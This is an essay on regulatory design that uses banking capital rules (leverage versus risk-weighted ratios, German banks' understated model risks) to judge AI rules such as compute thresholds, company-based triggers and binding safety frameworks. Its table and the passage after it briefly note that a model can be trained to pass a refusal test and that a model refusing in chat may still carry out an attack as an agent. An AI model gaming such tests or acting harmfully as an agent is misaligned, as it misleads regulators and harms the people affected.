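Bank regulators have tried both simple and complex rules for capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The simple measure, the leverage ratio, is capital divided by total assets. The complex measure first multiplies each asset by a risk weight, so a safe government bond counts for less than a risky loan.

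Suppose a bank has €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, half in government bonds with a risk weight of zero and half in company loans with a risk weight of 50 per cent. Its leverage ratio is 4 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets are €25 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 16 per cent. If the bank then adopts a model that lowers the loans' weight to 30 per cent, its risk-weighted ratio rises to about 27 per cent while its leverage ratio stays at 4 per cent, although the loans are exactly as risky as before.

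The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* describes capital rules before 1988, when the first international Basel Accord set common ones. Some countries used a leverage ratio, while regulators in others set risk weights for a few types of asset. The second accord let large banks estimate risks with their own models.

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Haldane, who was in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and his colleague Madouros examined whether the added complexity had helped. Rogers, in *Fewer and simple regulatory ratios floated by BoE's Haldane*, reports that they looked at 100 of the world's most active banks at the end of 2006, 37 of which needed public aid during the financial crisis. They compared how well different measures would have picked out the banks that failed.

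"The Dog and the Frisbee" (Haldane and Madouros, Bank of England, 2012) reports that the leverage ratio and simple measures based on market prices predicted bank failure better than risk-weighted measures and models with many indicators. It argues that complex methods become unreliable when there are few past cases to learn from. With only 37 troubled banks, a model with 20 indicators has fewer than two cases per indicator, so coincidences can easily look like patterns. The title refers to the simple rule of thumb that lets dogs and people catch a frisbee without solving the equations for its flight.

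José De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on the Dog and the Frisbee*, found the evidence for simple measures persuasive, but other studies give them less of an advantage. Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000), in *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, studied American bank failures around 1990. The leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure equally well over periods of less than two years, but the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. Mayes and Stremmel (2014) found only a slight advantage for the leverage ratio in data from 1992 to 2012.

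Banks would also adapt to a simple rule. The bank in the example could sell all its bonds and buy more company loans with the money. It would then be much riskier, and its risk-weighted ratio would fall from 16 to 8 per cent, but its leverage ratio would still be 4 per cent. A measure that predicted failures when many banks had little reason to manipulate it may therefore work less well once every bank has to meet it.

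The BSA, which represents British building societies, wanted the leverage ratio to be only a cross-check on risk-weighted capital. Its members stood to benefit, because they mostly hold mortgages, which usually have low risk weights. But the bond example supports using both measures. The third Basel Accord does this by setting a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent alongside the risk-weighted requirements.

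A study of German banks is closer to the problem of AI companies that assess their own risks. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) uses loan records from after 2007, when Germany let banks calculate capital requirements with their own models. Banks switched at different times, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new systems.

The banks' estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans that banks made under the new system defaulted more often than those under the old one, yet had lower risk weights. Honest mistakes could explain this, since the models were new and the financial crisis followed soon after. But the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave regulators.

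The interest rates were useful evidence because the banks had set them for a different purpose. Similarly, an AI regulator has good reason to ask for the test results if a developer reports that its model can't work alone for long periods, but its sales staff offer customers an agent that can work unattended for a week.

The banking evidence is a limited guide to AI. Researchers could judge the ratios against dozens of real failures, but there has been no comparable set of AI catastrophes, and regulators can't wait for one. Accountants have spent many decades agreeing how to measure a bank's assets, whereas AI companies have no equivalent measure of total risk. Capital protects a bank directly by absorbing losses, while limiting a model's training doesn't necessarily make it safe. Still, the German results support having at least one requirement that a company can't relax by changing its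 own assessment.

### Five AI rules compared

The table compares five rules that governments use or could use. The refusal rate resembles the one in China's standard for chatbots.

| Rule | What reveals a breach | How well the rule tracks the harm | How a company can satisfy it without reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data | No summary on the company's website; training records, if the summary is false | Fairly well for copyright, poorly for dangerous abilities | Publish a summary that meets the template but tells readers little |
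| Report training above a compute threshold | Records of chips, energy use and training runs, compared with the company's reports | Roughly, since computing power is only a proxy for ability | Report the model and change nothing, or train just below the threshold |
| Refuse a set share of harmful requests | A test of the model's answers | Well for requests like those in the test, poorly for others | Train the model on questions close to those in the test |
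| Follow its own safety framework | Differences between the framework and the company's records or publications | Only as well as the company's promises do | Promise little, or promise it vaguely |
| Keep risk acceptable | Expert review of the model and its safeguards; sometimes an accident | Very well in principle | Underestimate the risk, or argue for a generous definition of "acceptable" |

The rule about acceptable risk covers what the public cares about, but an investigator would probably need months of work and several experts to prove a breach. She would need only a few minutes to prove that a developer hadn't published a training-data summary, but publishing one wouldn't stop the model from helping someone make a weapon.

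The refusal rate is easy to test and measures the model's behaviour directly. It works best when the regulator can list the harmful requests in advance and keep the test questions secret. It can't cover a danger nobody has thought of, and a model that refuses to explain an attack in a chat may still carry one out as an agent.

Some of these rules work better together. A regulator could use the compute threshold to decide which companies to supervise, and the acceptable-risk standard to decide what those companies owe the public. A breach of the reporting rule would then matter mainly because it had kept a company from being supervised.

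### Compute thresholds

Training a more capable model has usually taken more computing power, so legislators use the number of arithmetic operations as a rough guide to which models might be dangerous. The number is precise, and a developer can plan for it before training starts. Schuett and colleagues point out that it is also a proxy for a proxy, because computing power only suggests what a model can do, and its abilities only suggest how much risk it creates. They see thresholds as a first filter, and think a risk assessment should then determine whether the developer has further duties.

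A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below California's 10²⁶. Outsiders can't usually do this calculation, because leading developers seldom publish either figure.

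An investigator could also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose she knows that a company used 32,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the total would be about 10²⁶ operations. At 30 per cent it would be 7.5 × 10²⁵, and at 50 per cent about 1.2 × 10²⁶. She would need the company's training logs to tell whether it had crossed California's threshold.

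Even with the logs, people may disagree about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether to include the computing power that a company uses to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that failed. Suppose the main run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the artificial data 1.5 × 10²⁵ and the failed part 0.5 × 10²⁵. The company would be 10 per cent below California's threshold if only the main run counted, and 10 per cent above it if everything did. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, but this does not settle whether to count artificial data or failed runs.

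Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that training compute has become a worse guide to ability. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would also have used a threshold of 10²⁶. That month OpenAI introduced o1, which performs better when it uses more computing power after training to think about a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

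A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing power becomes cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, including companies far behind the frontier. To avoid this, SB 1047 covered a model only if the computing power used to train it also cost at least $100 million. That condition would exclude some ordinary models, but an investigator would then have to establish the cost of the computing power as well as the amount.

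Legislators could drop the proxy and regulate any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for or disclose such abilities. Because the public relies heavily on developers' own tests, regulators could end up with less evidence than they have now.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend heavily on AI research. Their illustrative threshold is more than $1 billion spent on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned for the current one.

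A company changes more slowly than its models, so legislators would need to update a trigger based on the company less often than one based on its models. It would also let regulators look at risks that don't belong to a single model, such as poor protection of trade secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems. A regulator could require a report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities the company had found, plus a report before any decision likely to increase them substantially. This would avoid arguments about whether an updated model was "new".

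Spending is in some respects easier to check than training compute, because large companies already keep accounts and many have outside auditors. But those accounts may not separate AI research from other research. A company that makes phones, advertises online and trains frontier models could argue for a long time about which salaries and data centres to include. The proposed definition also covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of making a model broadly capable, so an investigator might have to prove what the company was trying to achieve.

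A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. This answer is fairly convincing for the largest companies. It doesn't help with a small company whose cheap model can assist with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread that widely.

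SB 53 combines the two approaches. It covers all frontier developers through a compute threshold and uses a revenue threshold to assign heavier duties, many of which concern the whole company. Before California passed the law, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Whether binding frameworks reward vague promises

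A company that must follow its own framework has a reason to promise less. Suppose it is choosing between "outside evaluators will have 20 working days with every model before release" and "we will seek appropriate outside input". It expects to miss the 20-day target for one release in ten, and thinks the state would prove half of those breaches. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the precise promise would cost at most $50,000 per release in expected penalties, while the vague one would cost almost nothing.

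For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, $50,000 is too little to explain much. Bad publicity, or what it would lose by delaying a release to keep its word, would probably matter more, and the company faces both even when its framework isn't legally binding.

The timing of earlier changes also suggests that the law isn't the only cause. xAI weakened its promise about notifying law enforcement before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Companies knew that legislators were discussing such laws, so xAI may have been preparing for one, but it could equally have wanted more freedom for ordinary business reasons.

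Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a more important test, because it came after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the world could become less safe.

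That reason is about competition, not legal liability, though a company that feared liability might not say so. But Anthropic already had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the policy it weakened may not have been the one that SB 53 makes binding. The revision is therefore poor evidence that penalties make companies vaguer, and much better evidence that a company may abandon a burdensome promise that its competitors haven't made.

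The change also made the policy harder to check in one respect. To show that Anthropic should have paused, an investigator would now need to know how far ahead it was, which depends partly on models that other companies haven't released. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry weaken its standards. But the new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, and outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic publishes them.

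Legislators could give companies less reason to be vague by specifying the form of a promise while leaving some of its content to them. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. A hypothetical promise might read, "If the model completes more than 20 per cent of the tasks in this hacking test, we will not release it until our monitoring catches at least 95 per cent of staged attacks." An auditor can check both figures and see whether the company later lowers the 95 per cent to 80.

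A legislature could also write a default requirement for each topic and let a developer replace it only with an equally specific promise. A developer that promised only "appropriate outside input" would then have to follow the default, perhaps 20 working days of outside testing.

Some topics are readier for precise rules than others. A company that combined the best provisions Stelling and colleagues found in the 12 frameworks would score 75 per cent on governance, compared with a median of 20 per cent. On risk analysis and evaluation, it would score 39 per cent, against a median of 17 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed. Governments could therefore demand precise promises now about who approves a release and who audits the decision, and leave more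 room for judgement on how to measure new dangers.

### When simplicity helps

Simple rules work best when regulators can observe something close to the harm and know enough to say in advance what companies should do. The ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent partly meets both conditions, because the harmful image is itself an output. A simple rule about biological weapons is harder to write, since the harm may depend on small details of an answer and on what the user already knows.

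A rule that uses a substitute for the harm usually moves the difficult judgement elsewhere. With a compute threshold, officials don't have to decide at the start whether a model is dangerous, but they must decide which operations count and whether the threshold still catches the right models. With a binding framework, the state can check whether a company kept its promises, but the company has first decided how much to promise.

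Precise rules about records can still help when the main duty has to stay flexible. A law could require companies to keep risk acceptable and, before each release, to write down their assessment, name the person who approved it and send the regulator a dated copy. An investigator would still need experts to judge whether the assessment was sound, but could quickly check whether it existed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of companies that skip the assessment have no dated record of one. Without a record-keeping rule, 20 per cent of companies that did the assessment have no record either, so a missing record has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the investigator started with a 10 per cent probability that the company had skipped the assessment, a missing record would raise it to 25 per cent. If the rule cut the 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the ratio would be 30 and the probability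 would rise to about 77 per cent. The rule would also give companies that skip the assessment more reason to invent a record, so the law should require companies to send the regulator a copy before release, when they can't yet know which questions an investigator will ask.
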